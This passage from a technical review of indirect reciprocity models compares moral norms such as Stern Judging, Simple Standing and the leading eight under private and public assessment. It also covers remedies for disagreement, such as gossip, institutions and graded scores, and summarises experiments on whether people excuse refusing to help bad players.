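| L5 | 42.3% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 49.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7 (Staying) | 5.0% | 15.2% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| L8 (Judging) | 0.0% | below 0.1% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

L5 is the clearest case of a norm that resists mutants but seldom becomes common. A single ALLC or ALLD player takes over a population of L5 followers less than 0.1% of the time. Yet an evolving population follows L5 only 0.5% of the time, because once everyone plays ALLD, the population almost never changes strategy. Stern Judging neither resists mutants nor becomes common. Its followers' private opinions of one another decay to chance, and a single ALLD player takes over 40% of the time.

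L1 and L3 lose to ALLC at almost the same rate. They differ mainly in how they assess a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient: L1 labels the donor bad, and L3 labels the donor good. Among defectors, nearly every interaction is a refusal of this kind or soon leads to one. L1 takes over ALLD more than twice as often as a neutral mutant would, while the time shares imply that L3 takes over ALLD roughly once in 2,000 attempts.

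The same difference already matters under public assessment. If observers excuse only good donors, a defector can stay in good standing by refusing bad recipients but cannot regain it that way. Setting aside the donors' own behaviour, the share of good players in an ALLD population then satisfies

$$g = \mu + (1-2\mu)\,g(1-g),$$

which gives 19% at a 5% error rate, compared with 50% under L3 to L6. A lone follower of L7 loses 0.19 points per round. A lone follower of L1 loses 0.23, because it also helps bad recipients when in bad standing itself. The leading eight all excuse a good donor who refuses a bad recipient, so that part of the excuse costs beginners relatively little. Extending it to bad donors costs them much more.

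*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces good and bad with graded scores, which reduces the effect of single mistakes. It reports that populations then follow L1, L2 and L7 more than 80% of the time. L3 to L6 still fail to evolve, since their followers hardly ever displace ALLD.

Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, started with populations that already followed one of the leading eight and introduced an ALLD player about once every ten time steps. They set $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, and placed players on networks where they could learn reputations from a partner's neighbours and copy successful neighbours. With complete and accurate information, all eight norms kept cooperation high. As information became scarcer, L3 to L6 failed first. When players copied the best strategy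 in the whole population, these four norms collapsed if fewer than a quarter of a player's neighbours knew the player's latest reputation. L7 and L8 were usually the most resistant, especially when players copied only their neighbours. Since ALLD was the only mutant, the results don't show whether ALLC could have weakened these norms.

L2 was the most successful norm in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, but average cooperation rarely exceeded 65% because L2 followers take a long time to settle disagreements, and new errors occur in the meantime. L2 also resisted unconditional cooperators (ALLC) and unconditional defectors (ALLD) over a range of benefits where another mutant could invade. When $b$ was between 1.5 and 5, the invading mutant judged exactly like L2 except that it condemned good donors for refusing to help bad recipients.

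In Schmid's simulations with more frequent mutation, L1 or L7 can coexist with ALLC for long periods, although ALLD can still invade these mixtures by chance. Cooperation is highest when players try a random strategy in 1% to 10% of updates.

### Why no cooperative rule was stable against every other rule

Perret and colleagues allowed a much wider set of mutants but left out chance by modelling an infinite population. Players either helped only those they thought good, using any of 256 rules for judging others up to the third order, or played ALLC or ALLD. Without errors, 15 cooperative rules were stable whatever people's initial opinions, provided the benefit was high enough. Four needed only $b > c$. Another seven needed a benefit of at least $2c$, because their followers thought well of defectors half the time. For the last four, the required benefit depended on initial opinions, because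 defectors roughly kept the reputations they started with. If 90% of initial opinions were favourable, the benefit had to exceed ten times the cost.

One of the four strongest rules condemns good donors who refuse bad recipients. This does no harm when there are no errors, because all the rule's followers come to think well of one another and never have to refuse each other. Once errors occurred, none of the 15 rules remained stable, and the only stable strategy was always-defect (ALLD).

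This seems to contradict Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's finding that Simple Standing can be stable with errors. The results differ partly because the studies consider different mutants, but also because they make different assumptions about who observes each act. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everyone sees every act, so two people's opinions of a third are usually based on the same events. Perret and colleagues assumed a small number of observers in an infinite population, so two people almost never judge someone on the same act, and their opinions are statistically independent.

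For discriminators using a second-order norm, independence makes it impossible to keep out both ALLD and ALLC. Let $p$ be the chance that a random person thinks well of a resident, and let $R(Y,A)$ again be the chance of a good verdict after action $A$ toward someone the observer considers $Y$. The average reputational gain from helping is

$$X = p\,[R(G,C)-R(G,D)] + (1-p)\,[R(B,C)-R(B,D)].$$

An observer's opinion of the recipient now carries no information about the donor's opinion, so $X$ is the same whether the donor thinks the recipient good or bad. The residents' leads are

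$$p\,(bX-c)\ \text{over ALLD},\qquad (1-p)\,(c-bX)\ \text{over ALLC}.$$

If one lead is positive, the other must be negative. An observer can still look at the recipient's reputation, but the norm has the same weakness as image scoring, because it cannot reward donors for refusing to help people the donors consider bad. Without errors, $p$ can reach 1, and residents tie with ALLC. Perret and colleagues count a tie as successful resistance, so cooperative rules can be stable in their error-free model.

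*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) proves that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent. Such norms may still be common for a time in a finite population. At $b = 20c$, Perret and colleagues found that one of the formerly stable rules beat most mutants by a larger payoff margin than ALLD did. They suggest that this rule could be more common than ALLD if selection were weak enough for chance to matter.

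### When all third-order norms compete

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, allowed all 2,080 distinct combinations of a third-order assessment rule and an action rule as mutants, and let chance affect which ones spread. Of these combinations, 136 always defect and another 136 always cooperate, whatever their assessment rules. Finding the fixation probability for every pair in a population of 50 took about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer. Opinions were private, but everyone saw every act, and the main setting used $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and a 1% assessment error rate.

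In a single well-mixed population, cooperation was almost absent when players could use only second-order norms, and it was still below 20% with third-order norms. L1, L2 and L7 could replace ALLD, but ALLC could then replace them, either directly or after another norm had taken over. ALLD then replaced ALLC.

L3 was among the more common cooperative strategies, although it could almost never replace ALLD directly. Once L1, L2 or L7 had established cooperation, L3 could enter the population by outperforming L2 or by drifting into L1 or L7. Testing L3 against only ALLC and ALLD leaves out these routes. It also overstates the success of L2, which resists ALLC well but loses to norms such as L1 that cooperate more reliably after mistakes.

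Murase and Hilbe divided a population into many groups of 50. Players interacted only within their own group and usually copied strategies from its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group or tried a new strategy. Almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates, as long as third-order norms were available. With second-order norms alone, cooperation usually stayed below 50%.

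The groups make it easier for cooperation to spread. Suppose everyone in one group cooperates and earns about 4 points per round, while everyone in another defects and earns nothing. With $s = 1$, a defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator from the other group copies the cooperator about 98% of the time, while the cooperator copies the defector only about 2% of the time. L1 therefore enters groups of defectors often, and each time it has a reasonable chance of taking over.

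Some groups of defectors also survive, which helps keep out ALLC. If a group becomes entirely ALLC, defection can quickly take over once one member copies a defector from another group, whereas an L1 group resists. ALLC therefore cannot spread through the whole population before defectors reappear. This requires enough groups to keep different strategies present at once.

### Why the studies rank norms differently

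| Study | Opinions | Competing strategies | Population | Result with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacheco and colleagues | public within each tribe | 16 action rules within tribes, 256 assessment rules between them | 64 tribes of 64 | Stern Judging spreads |
| Santos and colleagues | public, with a few misreadings | 4 action rules under a fixed norm | 5 to 130 people | Stern Judging gives the most cooperation |
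| Hilbe and colleagues | private | one leading-eight norm, ALLC and ALLD | 50 people | L2 is the most common cooperative norm |
| Perret and colleagues | private and independent | 258 strategies | infinite | only ALLD is stable |
| Murase and Hilbe | private, but everyone sees every act | 2,080 strategies | 50 people, or many groups of 50 | ALLD is common in one population, L1 across many groups |

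Stern Judging succeeds in Pacheco and colleagues' grouped model and L1 in Murase and Hilbe's, a difference that group structure alone cannot explain. In the first model, each tribe has a single shared opinion, so condemning people who help bad recipients is safe and helps stop ALLC. In the second, members of a group can disagree, and condemning such help spreads disagreement. L1 therefore gains an advantage by approving of it, and the surviving groups of defectors hold back ALLC instead.

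The models also differ in who first adopts a new norm. In the tribal model, a whole community adopts a new assessment rule together. In Murase and Hilbe's model, one person adopts it and has to earn more than neighbours who still use the old rule. A newcomer using L3 or L6 does especially badly among defectors, because these norms assign many of them good reputations and the newcomer therefore helps them.

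## Ways of bringing opinions back into agreement

When people judge one another privately, Stern Judging gives residents and unconditional defectors (ALLD) equally good reputations, and Simple Standing allows unconditional cooperators (ALLC) to invade. Disagreement causes both failures, so modellers have looked for ways to reduce it. People could gossip, accept the verdicts of a public institution, or judge a refusal by what the donor believed. They could also score others instead of sorting them into good and bad, or update their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor.

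### How much agreement is enough

Murase and Hilbe, in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, treat public and private assessment as two ends of one scale. Let $p_G$ be the chance that Otto thinks Rob is good if Olga thinks Rob is good, and $p_B$ the same chance if Olga thinks Rob is bad. Under public assessment, $p_G = 1$ and $p_B = 0$. If opinions are independent, both equal $p$, the average share of people who think well of a resident.

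Under Simple Standing, helping earns a donor a better reputation than refusing only among observers who think the recipient is good. With assessment errors at rate $e$, helping someone the donor thinks is good therefore returns $(1-2e)\,p_G\,b$ on average. Helping someone the donor thinks is bad returns $(1-2e)\,p_B\,b$. Discriminating is the best policy when the cost lies between the two:

$$(1-2e)\,p_B\,b \;<\; c \;<\; (1-2e)\,p_G\,b.$$

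The right-hand inequality prevents ALLD from invading, and the left-hand one prevents ALLC from invading. In the running example ($b = 3$, $c = 1$, $e = 0.05$), $p_G$ must be above 37% and $p_B$ below 37%.

Stern Judging needs more agreement to keep out ALLD, because observers who think the recipient is bad also judge anyone who helps that recipient to be bad. The same inequalities apply with $2p_G - 1$ and $2p_B - 1$ in place of $p_G$ and $p_B$, so $p_G$ must be above 69% and $p_B$ below 69%. Murase and Hilbe show that two conditions of this kind are enough to keep out every mutant action rule, including rules that help at random.

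If everyone sees every act, $p_G$ is 94% and $p_B$ is 55% under Simple Standing. People mostly agree about residents in good standing, but when one person thinks a resident is bad, more than half of the others still think the resident is good. This is why ALLC can invade but ALLD can't.

### Gossip

Murase and Hilbe apply their conditions to a gossip model by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues. In each round, everyone plays with everyone else, and each person judges each of the others from one randomly chosen game, so people start with independent opinions. They then gossip. Each time, one randomly chosen person replaces their opinion of a third party with someone else's. Gossip of duration $\tau$ removes a share $1 - \exp(-\tau)$ of the disagreements.

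The next table shows how this affects reputations in the running example. Each entry is the average share of people who think well of a player.

| Disagreements removed | Residents, Stern Judging | ALLD, Stern Judging | Residents, Simple Standing | ALLD, Simple Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 81% | 22% |
| 20% | 61% | 40% | 87% | 17% |
| 40% | 74% | 28% | 90% | 14% |
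| 60% | 87% | 17% | 93% | 12% |
| 100% | 95% | 9.5% | 95% | 9.5% |

Under Stern Judging, gossip has to remove just over 20% of disagreements to keep out ALLD, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.22$. At that level, residents and ALLD players earn the same, about 1.21 per round. Simple Standing keeps out ALLD without any gossip, but gossip has to remove 60% of disagreements ($\tau = 0.92$) before residents can also resist ALLC. Stern Judging therefore needs less gossip than Simple Standing to become stable, even though it does worst without gossip.

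In a group of 100, even 20% takes enough talking for each person to replace their opinion of each other person about 11 times per round, or about 46 times for Simple Standing. Random copying is inefficient because one person's switch from good to bad often offsets another's switch from bad to good. The number of replacements per opinion also grows in proportion to group size. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits how large a group can be and still cooperate through reputation, and they relate this to Dunbar's number, a proposed limit on the size of human social groups.

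The model assumes that people repeat opinions faithfully. Gossip spreads any opinion equally well, so a defector's friends could use it to spread praise. Gossip also takes time, which the model leaves out. Murase and Hilbe also suggest that mutants might invade by judging others under a norm that produces more agreement than the residents' norm, but they did not test this.

### Public institutions

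An institution can produce agreement with far fewer messages, because everyone copies the same source. Suppose it picks one observer's opinion of a player and everyone adopts it. Doing this for 20% of players in each round removes 20% of disagreements, and the table above applies. Under Stern Judging, the institution must cover just over one player in five to keep out ALLD. Under Simple Standing, it must cover three in five to keep out ALLC as well. If it covers everyone, the result is public assessment.

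An institution can also be more accurate than a single observer. If three observers judge each act by majority vote and each independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, the error rate falls to 0.7%. Under either norm, residents are then in good standing 99.3% of the time and ALLD players 1.4% of the time.

The drawback is that everyone shares the institution's mistakes. If it wrongly judges Rob to be bad, he loses everyone's help until the next verdict, instead of the one person's help he would lose through a private misjudgement. Corruption also matters more, because everyone acts on a bought verdict. With a 5% error rate and verdicts on everyone, an ALLD player who could buy a good verdict in about 60% of its turns would earn more than the residents, before subtracting the price of the bribes. The institution also depends on people's willingness to accept its verdicts, which Arunas Radzvilavicius,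 Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin studied in 2021.

### Judging from the donor's point of view

Observers could also judge donors by the donors' own opinions of the recipient. If Dana refuses Rob because she thinks he is bad, Olga could excuse her even though Olga thinks he is good. Radzvilavicius, Alexander Stewart and Plotkin studied this in 2019 as "empathetic moral evaluation". Olga and Dana still disagree about Rob, but their disagreement no longer damages Dana's reputation.

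If observers take the donor's view 20% of the time, the effect on reputations is the same as if gossip had removed 20% of disagreements. The thresholds are therefore also the same, just over 20% for Stern Judging and 60% for Simple Standing. This assumes that ALLD players form opinions of recipients in the usual way but ignore those opinions when acting. Observers who take an ALLD player's view then usually find that it refused to help someone it thought was good.

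A defector has an incentive to claim that it thinks every recipient is bad. If observers who take its view believe the claim, then under Stern Judging the defector earns more than the residents however often observers take the donor's view. Under Simple Standing, it earns more when they do so over 60% of the time, but ALLC invades when they do so less often, so no level protects the residents from both. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's ALLB mutant would not have to lie, because it does judge everyone bad. This remedy therefore works only if observers have some independent way to learn what a donor thinks, for example by checking whether the donor ever helps anyone.

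Donors could instead try to please others by acting on what those others think of the recipient, a strategy Krellner and Han have studied. This gives an ALLD player no excuse for defecting, but donors have to find out what others think before they act.

### Graded scores

When reputations can only be good or bad, a single mistake can turn a good one bad. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Laura Schmid and colleagues let each observer keep a score for every player, for example from −5 to +5. The observer adds a point after an act they approve of and subtracts one after an act they disapprove of. A player with a score of zero or more counts as good, both when observers judge an act and when donors decide whether to help. People seem to use at least one grade between good and bad, since participants in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve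 and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* rated recipients they knew nothing about as neutral.

Scores magnify differences in how often observers approve of people. If an observer approves of a share $u$ of someone's acts, independently each time, and scores run from $-R$ to $+R$, the long-run chance that the person counts as good is

$$\frac{r^{R}\,(1-r^{R+1})}{1-r^{2R+1}}, \qquad r = \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

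With $R = 5$, someone who earns approval 70% of the time counts as good 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for someone who earns it 30% of the time. Residents therefore don't need near-complete agreement, as long as observers approve of them clearly more than half the time and of ALLD clearly less than half the time.

This can restore agreement even under Stern Judging. If everyone starts with a good reputation and observers err 5% of the time, they approve of 95% of what residents do. A resident's score then almost never falls below zero, so observers rarely disagree about a recipient, and they approve of what ALLD does only about 5% of the time.

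Schmid and colleagues simulated populations with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators (ALLC), unconditional defectors (ALLD) and followers of one of the leading eight norms. Scores helped followers of all eight norms recognise defectors and think well of one another. L1 and L7 gave the most accurate reputations. When reputations have only two values, followers of L8 end up thinking everyone is bad. With scores, they identified defectors well but often thought badly of unconditional cooperators. When strategies could evolve, four of the eight norms sustained cooperation rates well above 75%, even if observers misperceived 10% of acts.

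Schmid and colleagues also followed a single disagreement in a population with no further errors. With scores, the population was at least as likely to return to agreement as with two-valued reputations, and it took no more steps on average. Recovery time grew in proportion to population size $N$, while with two-valued reputations it can grow as fast as $N \log N$.

Scores don't make it easier for cooperation to start in a population of unconditional defectors (ALLD) under Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Roughly half the defectors still have a score of zero or more, so a newcomer who follows either norm wastes help on them.

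The other drawback is that scores correct slowly. A defector who starts at +5 can refuse six good recipients before its score falls below zero, and in a group whose members interact only a few times, the interactions may end before then. A reformed defector at −5 has to earn approval five times before anyone will help.

### Rating people by how others treat them

The remedies described so far do not change the recipient's reputation during an interaction. Tham and colleagues' model, published in August 2026, updates it along with the donor's. Their most effective rule, "recipient image scoring", rates people as good if they receive help and bad if they don't. In Kobe University's account of the study, Tham explains that if Alice sees Bob help Charlie, she can infer that Bob, at least, considers Charlie worth helping.

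Suppose Olga thinks Rob is good and Otto thinks he is bad when Dana decides whether to help him. Both will then think Rob is good if she helps and bad if she refuses, so they come to agree about him without communicating. Under Stern Judging, they still disagree about Dana until the next time someone helps her or refuses to.

Everyone can tell from Dana's decision what she thinks of Rob. If 90% of people think well of Rob, his next donor will help him 90% of the time, and nearly everyone will then think well of him. The other 10% of the time, the donor will refuse, and nearly everyone will think badly of him. Apart from errors, Rob's average reputation stays the same, but people no longer disagree about him.

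The effect on ALLD is easy to calculate for Stern Judging. Suppose everyone sees every act, people are equally often donors and recipients, and observers make independent errors at rate $e$ when they judge either one. With $\delta = 1-2e$, the average share of people who think well of a resident is

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{\delta^3}{2(2-\delta)(2-\delta^2)}.$$

For an ALLD player, the share is

$$H = \frac12 - \frac{\delta}{2-\delta}\left(p - \frac12\right).$$

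As errors become rare, $p$ approaches 1 and $H$ approaches 0. The next table gives results for the running example, including those for Simple Standing.

| | Stern Judging | Stern Judging with recipient rule | Simple Standing | Simple Standing with recipient rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who think well of a resident | 50% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| People who think well of ALLD | 50% | 27% | 14% | 20% |
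| Residents earn | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| ALLD earns | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| ALLC earns | 0.50 | 1.18 | 1.85 | 1.73 |

Under Stern Judging, the rule raises $p_G$ from 50% to 90%, and residents resist ALLD once the benefit exceeds 1.54 times the cost. Without the rule, they cannot resist ALLD at any benefit. Under Simple Standing, the rule narrows the gap between residents and ALLD, because observers now make mistakes about recipients as well as donors. But it also makes ALLC less successful, so residents can resist ALLC up to a benefit of about 3.2 times the cost, compared with 2.04 without the rule.

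Tham and colleagues also used the supercomputer Fugaku to test more than a million combinations of norms. Kobe University reports that 61 were evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative, and that all 61 updated the recipient's reputation in some way. Under public assessment, by contrast, the leading eight are stable and cooperative without such updates, so updating recipients' reputations seems to matter much more when people form their own opinions.

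The rule's main drawback is that it harms people whom others refuse by mistake. If Dana wrongly thinks Rob is bad and refuses him, everyone who sees the refusal thinks he is bad too. The next donor then refuses him for that reason, which seems to confirm the first refusal. In the model, Rob regains his good reputation by helping someone on his next turn as donor, and he is refused once more on average before then. A real group that shuns Rob may never give him the chance to help. Tham warns that the same tendency could lead to exclusion or bullying, and says that researchers still need to test whether people form reputations this way.

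Recipient image scoring also makes failed help more damaging. Under the leading eight with public reputations, one failed attempt to help leads to one further refusal, because only the donor loses their good reputation. With recipient image scoring, the recipient loses theirs too, so there are two further refusals. The formulas in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* show that the rule doesn't raise the benefit needed to keep out ALLD. That benefit remains just above the cost when errors are rare.

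### When a refusal improves the recipient's reputation

Observers would also agree about Rob if they all thought better of him after someone refused to cooperate with him. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, cite evidence of a similar "virtuous victim" effect, in which victims of crime gain reputation, and note that some people exploit it. This kind of agreement can protect ALLD, because defectors are often refused cooperation and would gain reputation from it.

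Glaubitz and Fu studied this under public assessment. In their model, a share $q$ of reputation updates concerns donors and a share $1-q$ concerns recipients. Residents judge donors by one of the leading eight norms. Under the norms that Glaubitz and Fu call forgiving, a bad recipient becomes good when a good donor refuses to help.

Consider an ALLD player among good residents, with no errors:

- When it is in good standing, residents help it. It becomes bad the next time observers judge it as a donor, because it refuses a good recipient.
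- When it is in bad standing, residents refuse it. It becomes good the next time observers judge it as a recipient, because someone has just refused it.

It therefore loses its good reputation at rate $q$ and regains it at rate $1-q$, so it is in good standing a share $1-q$ of the time. It earns $b(1-q)$ per round without ever helping anyone, while residents earn $b-c$. Residents do better when

$$b - c > b(1-q), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{q}.$$

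If observers judge donors and recipients equally often, the benefit must be more than twice the cost for residents to resist invasion by ALLD. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, ALLD earns 1.50 and residents earn 2. If only a quarter of updates concern donors, ALLD earns 2.25 and can invade.

Observers might instead clear a refused recipient only some of the time. If they do so with probability $f$, the same calculation gives

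$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{f\,(1-q)}{q}.$$

For $q = 1/2$ this is $1+f$, which matches Murase and Hilbe's condition. Every increase in forgiveness therefore raises the benefit that residents need.

In return, forgiveness limits the damage from mistakes. Glaubitz and Fu give approximations for the cooperation rate when errors are rare. The table uses these approximations, assuming equal updating of donors and recipients and a 1% rate each for failed help and assessment error.

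| Reputation of a bad recipient after refusal | Reputation of a good recipient after refusal | Cooperation rate | $b/c$ must exceed about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | good | 97.5% | 2 |
| good | bad | 97% | 2 |
| bad | good | 96% | 1 |
| bad | bad (as in recipient image scoring) | 95% | 1 |

In the third row, observers sympathise only with victims who were already in good standing. This recovers some of the cooperation lost to errors without helping ALLD, which is in bad standing when residents refuse it. But observers have to agree on who was in good standing before the refusal. Recipient image scoring ignores the recipient's earlier reputation, so it can bring observers who disagree about Rob back into agreement.

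Glaubitz and Fu also compared how many defectors each kind of norm can overcome, with $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and 1% error rates. Populations with unforgiving norms, which leave a refused bad recipient in bad standing, recovered from a larger share of ALLD players than populations with forgiving norms. Populations with either kind of norm lost this ability as $q$ approached zero, because observers rarely judged anyone by whether they helped. When they let $q$ evolve, populations tended to keep updating recipients to some extent. Populations settled into cooperation under some norms, but cooperation could collapse under others.

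## Whether people excuse defection against bad players

Under every norm in the leading eight, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. Theory can show how this rule affects cooperation, but experiments are needed to find out whether people follow it. Some experimenters let people play for money and record whom they help. Others describe a refusal and ask people to rate the person who refused. The results vary, partly because the tasks demand different amounts of memory and attention.

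### Refusing a player who never helps

In a 2000 experiment, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had eight groups of ten Swiss students play a donation game in which a donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient gained 4. In seven groups, the recipients who got money had been more helpful on average than those who got nothing. Image scoring and standing both predict this result, because people who often refuse to give lose their reputation under either rule.

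*Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment designed to distinguish image scoring from standing. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary participants and a "NO-player", whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every time, as ALLD would. Under both rules, donors should refuse to help the NO-player, but refusing lowers their own reputation only under image scoring.

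Over 16 rounds, the other participants refused donors who had refused the NO-player almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than standing predicted. These donors also compensated by being more generous to everyone else, which would make little sense if they expected others to excuse the refusal.

Twelve of the groups could see information about the recipient's own recipients, and eleven could see only what the recipient had done. The extra information made no obvious difference, perhaps because everyone had already watched all the interactions. Milinski and colleagues suggest that the standing strategy may demand too much working memory.

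Milinski develops this explanation in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the person refused was in good standing. That may depend on whether one of that person's earlier refusals was justified, and so on back through previous rounds. One missing observation can make the judgment impossible. A running score is easier to use, because someone with a score of +15 still looks helpful if an observer missed a few of their acts. This is a good reason to rely on scores in general, but it explains the NO-player result less well, since a player who refuses everyone is bad under either rule and observers can see this without looking far back.

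### Rating the person who refused

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, removed the memory problem by describing each situation in writing. They ran three experiments, each with 200 different participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing service. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and the colleague agrees or refuses. The worker who asks is either hard-working and well liked, or often takes time off for selfish reasons. The second was about neighbours asking for personal advice. The third described an anonymous money game in which the recipient had donated in either all or none of the last five rounds.

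Participants rated the donor on three five-point questions, such as whether the donor was reliable. The total could range from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median ratings.

| What the donor did | Restaurant | Neighbours | Money game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
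| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

People condemned refusing a good recipient less harshly when the scenario was framed as a money game. Their median rating for refusing a bad recipient was exactly neutral under every framing.

The median rating was neutral, and most participants gave a rating near the middle. The middle half of the ratings fell between 9 and 11 in the restaurant, 9 and 10 among neighbours, and 8 and 10 in the money game. The population therefore doesn't look like a mixture of image scorers, who would disapprove, and followers of Simple Standing, who would approve. Participants also approved of helping bad recipients, which counts as bad under both Stern Judging and Shunning.

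Yamamoto and colleagues could not tell whether a neutral rating meant "I don't know" or a deliberate decision to withhold judgement. Participants also knew nothing about the donor's past, so a neutral rating could have meant either that refusing a bad recipient makes any donor neutral or that it leaves the donor's reputation unchanged.

Yamamoto, Isamu Okada and Takahisa Suzuki separated these two possibilities in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They wrote 18 scenes that varied the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation (each good, bad or unknown) and whether the donor helped or refused. In November 2024 they collected 1,850 responses, again from a Japanese crowdsourcing service. Each participant judged one scene, giving about 100 responses per scene. In one scene, a well-liked worker with plenty of free time refuses to cover a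 shift for an unreliable colleague who wants to go to a concert.

The ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers labelled good, neutral and bad:

| Donor's earlier reputation | After helping anyone | After refusing a good or neutral recipient | After refusing a bad recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | good | neutral | good |
| neutral | good | bad | neutral |
| bad | neutral | bad | bad |

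Helping raises a donor's reputation by one step. Refusing usually lowers it by one step, but refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged. The neutral ratings of 2020 fit this pattern, since donors without a known past start neutral and stay there.

People seem to treat costly punishment similarly. In his review, Milinski reports that players gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, and that even justified punishment of defectors leaves the punisher's reputation unchanged.

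### What an unchanged reputation means for ALLD

Refusing a bad recipient leaves a donor's reputation unchanged. A good donor therefore stays good, as the leading eight require. An ALLD player with a bad reputation can't regain a good one this way, although it can under Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

If we ignore the neutral category, the participants' judgements match L1 (Standing). Participants excuse good donors for refusing bad recipients, don't excuse bad donors for it, and approve of helping bad recipients. Under Staying (L7), however, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient remains bad. L1 is one of the few norms that took over ALLD populations fairly often in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, so people's judgements seem quite well suited to resisting defectors.

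The match has limits. Gradual updating gives defectors some extra time, since an ALLD player that starts with a good reputation becomes bad only after refusing two good or neutral recipients. Bad is the lowest category, so the ratings can't show whether a bad donor's reputation falls further after refusing a good recipient. Participants read about a workplace where everyone agreed on reputations, so the experiment doesn't show how they would judge a refusal when people disagree about the recipient.

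### A model of gradual reputations

*Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* also tests these judgements in an evolutionary model. Everyone judges by the rule in the table above, and reputations are public. A donor's action rule specifies whether to help each type of recipient (good, neutral or bad), so there are eight possible rules, including ALLC and ALLD. The most successful cooperative rule is the "tolerant discriminator", which helps good and neutral recipients and refuses bad ones.

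Without errors, everyone in a population of tolerant discriminators has a good reputation and earns $b - c$, or 2 points, per round. A rare ALLD player's reputation falls to neutral on its first turn as donor and to bad on its second. Nobody helps it after that, so its long-run payoff is 0.

Tolerant discriminators are not evolutionarily stable, because unconditional cooperators (ALLC) earn the same payoff when everyone is good and can spread by drift. The researchers argue that a small, steady influx of new defectors keeps ALLC rare, because ALLC players lose payoff by helping them.

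They then simulated the model with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, letting some intended help fail and adding a steady inflow of players with random rules. Starting from an equal mix of all eight rules, the outcome depended on these two rates:

- With 2% failures and 2% newcomers, ALLD spread at first. A rule that helps only neutral recipients then took over, followed by discriminators who help only good recipients. Tolerant discriminators replaced those in turn, and cooperation rose to nearly 100%.
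- With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, the population remained at the second stage. Good, neutral and bad reputations were about equally common, so players helped only about a third of the time.

With both rates at 3%, tolerant discriminators won from all eight uniform starting populations, including one in which everyone played ALLD. Universal defection is easier to escape here than in most models because the model leaves out assessment errors. Defectors never get good reputations by mistake, so a lone discriminator doesn't help them. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to add these errors.

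The eight rules also ignore the donor's own reputation, so they leave out a simple way to exploit gradual updating. A player among tolerant discriminators could refuse to help when its own reputation is good and help when it is neutral. Its reputation would then alternate between the two, and it would receive help in both cases. In the running example, it would gain 3 points every round and lose 1 point every second round, averaging 2.5 per round while the residents earn 2. Judgements that stop ALLD from invading may therefore still allow players who defect half the time to invade. Experimenters have found people who behave somewhat like this and call them "cautious defectors".

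### Experiments in which people excuse refusals

The clearest evidence against the NO-player result comes from *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016). In its experiment, 160 people in the Netherlands played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also ask to see what the recipient had known about the other person when making one of those decisions. This information was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

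Donors mostly asked about refusals, and were most likely to ask when the recipient had sometimes helped and sometimes refused. Swakman and colleagues estimated that the odds of helping were about 16 times higher if the recipient had refused someone who never helped than if they had refused someone who always did. When the recipient had helped, whom they had helped changed the odds by a factor of less than three. This fits standing better than Stern Judging, which would also penalise people for helping bad players.

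These figures cover only donors who chose to ask, and many never did. When the researchers classified participants individually, the largest group considered only whether the recipient had helped. A substantial minority also responded to the background, and all but one of them rewarded people for refusing to help defectors.

Donors in the Dutch experiment had an easier task than those in the earlier one by Milinski and colleagues. They could look up the reason for a refusal on the screen, while the earlier donors had to follow seven players over 16 rounds. People may be willing to excuse a refusal but unable to keep track of who deserves to be excused. Reviewers have also interpreted a 2005 experiment by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels differently. Milinski says its results were similar to those with the NO-player, while Swakman and colleagues cite it as a sign that information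 about a recipient's recipient may promote cooperation.

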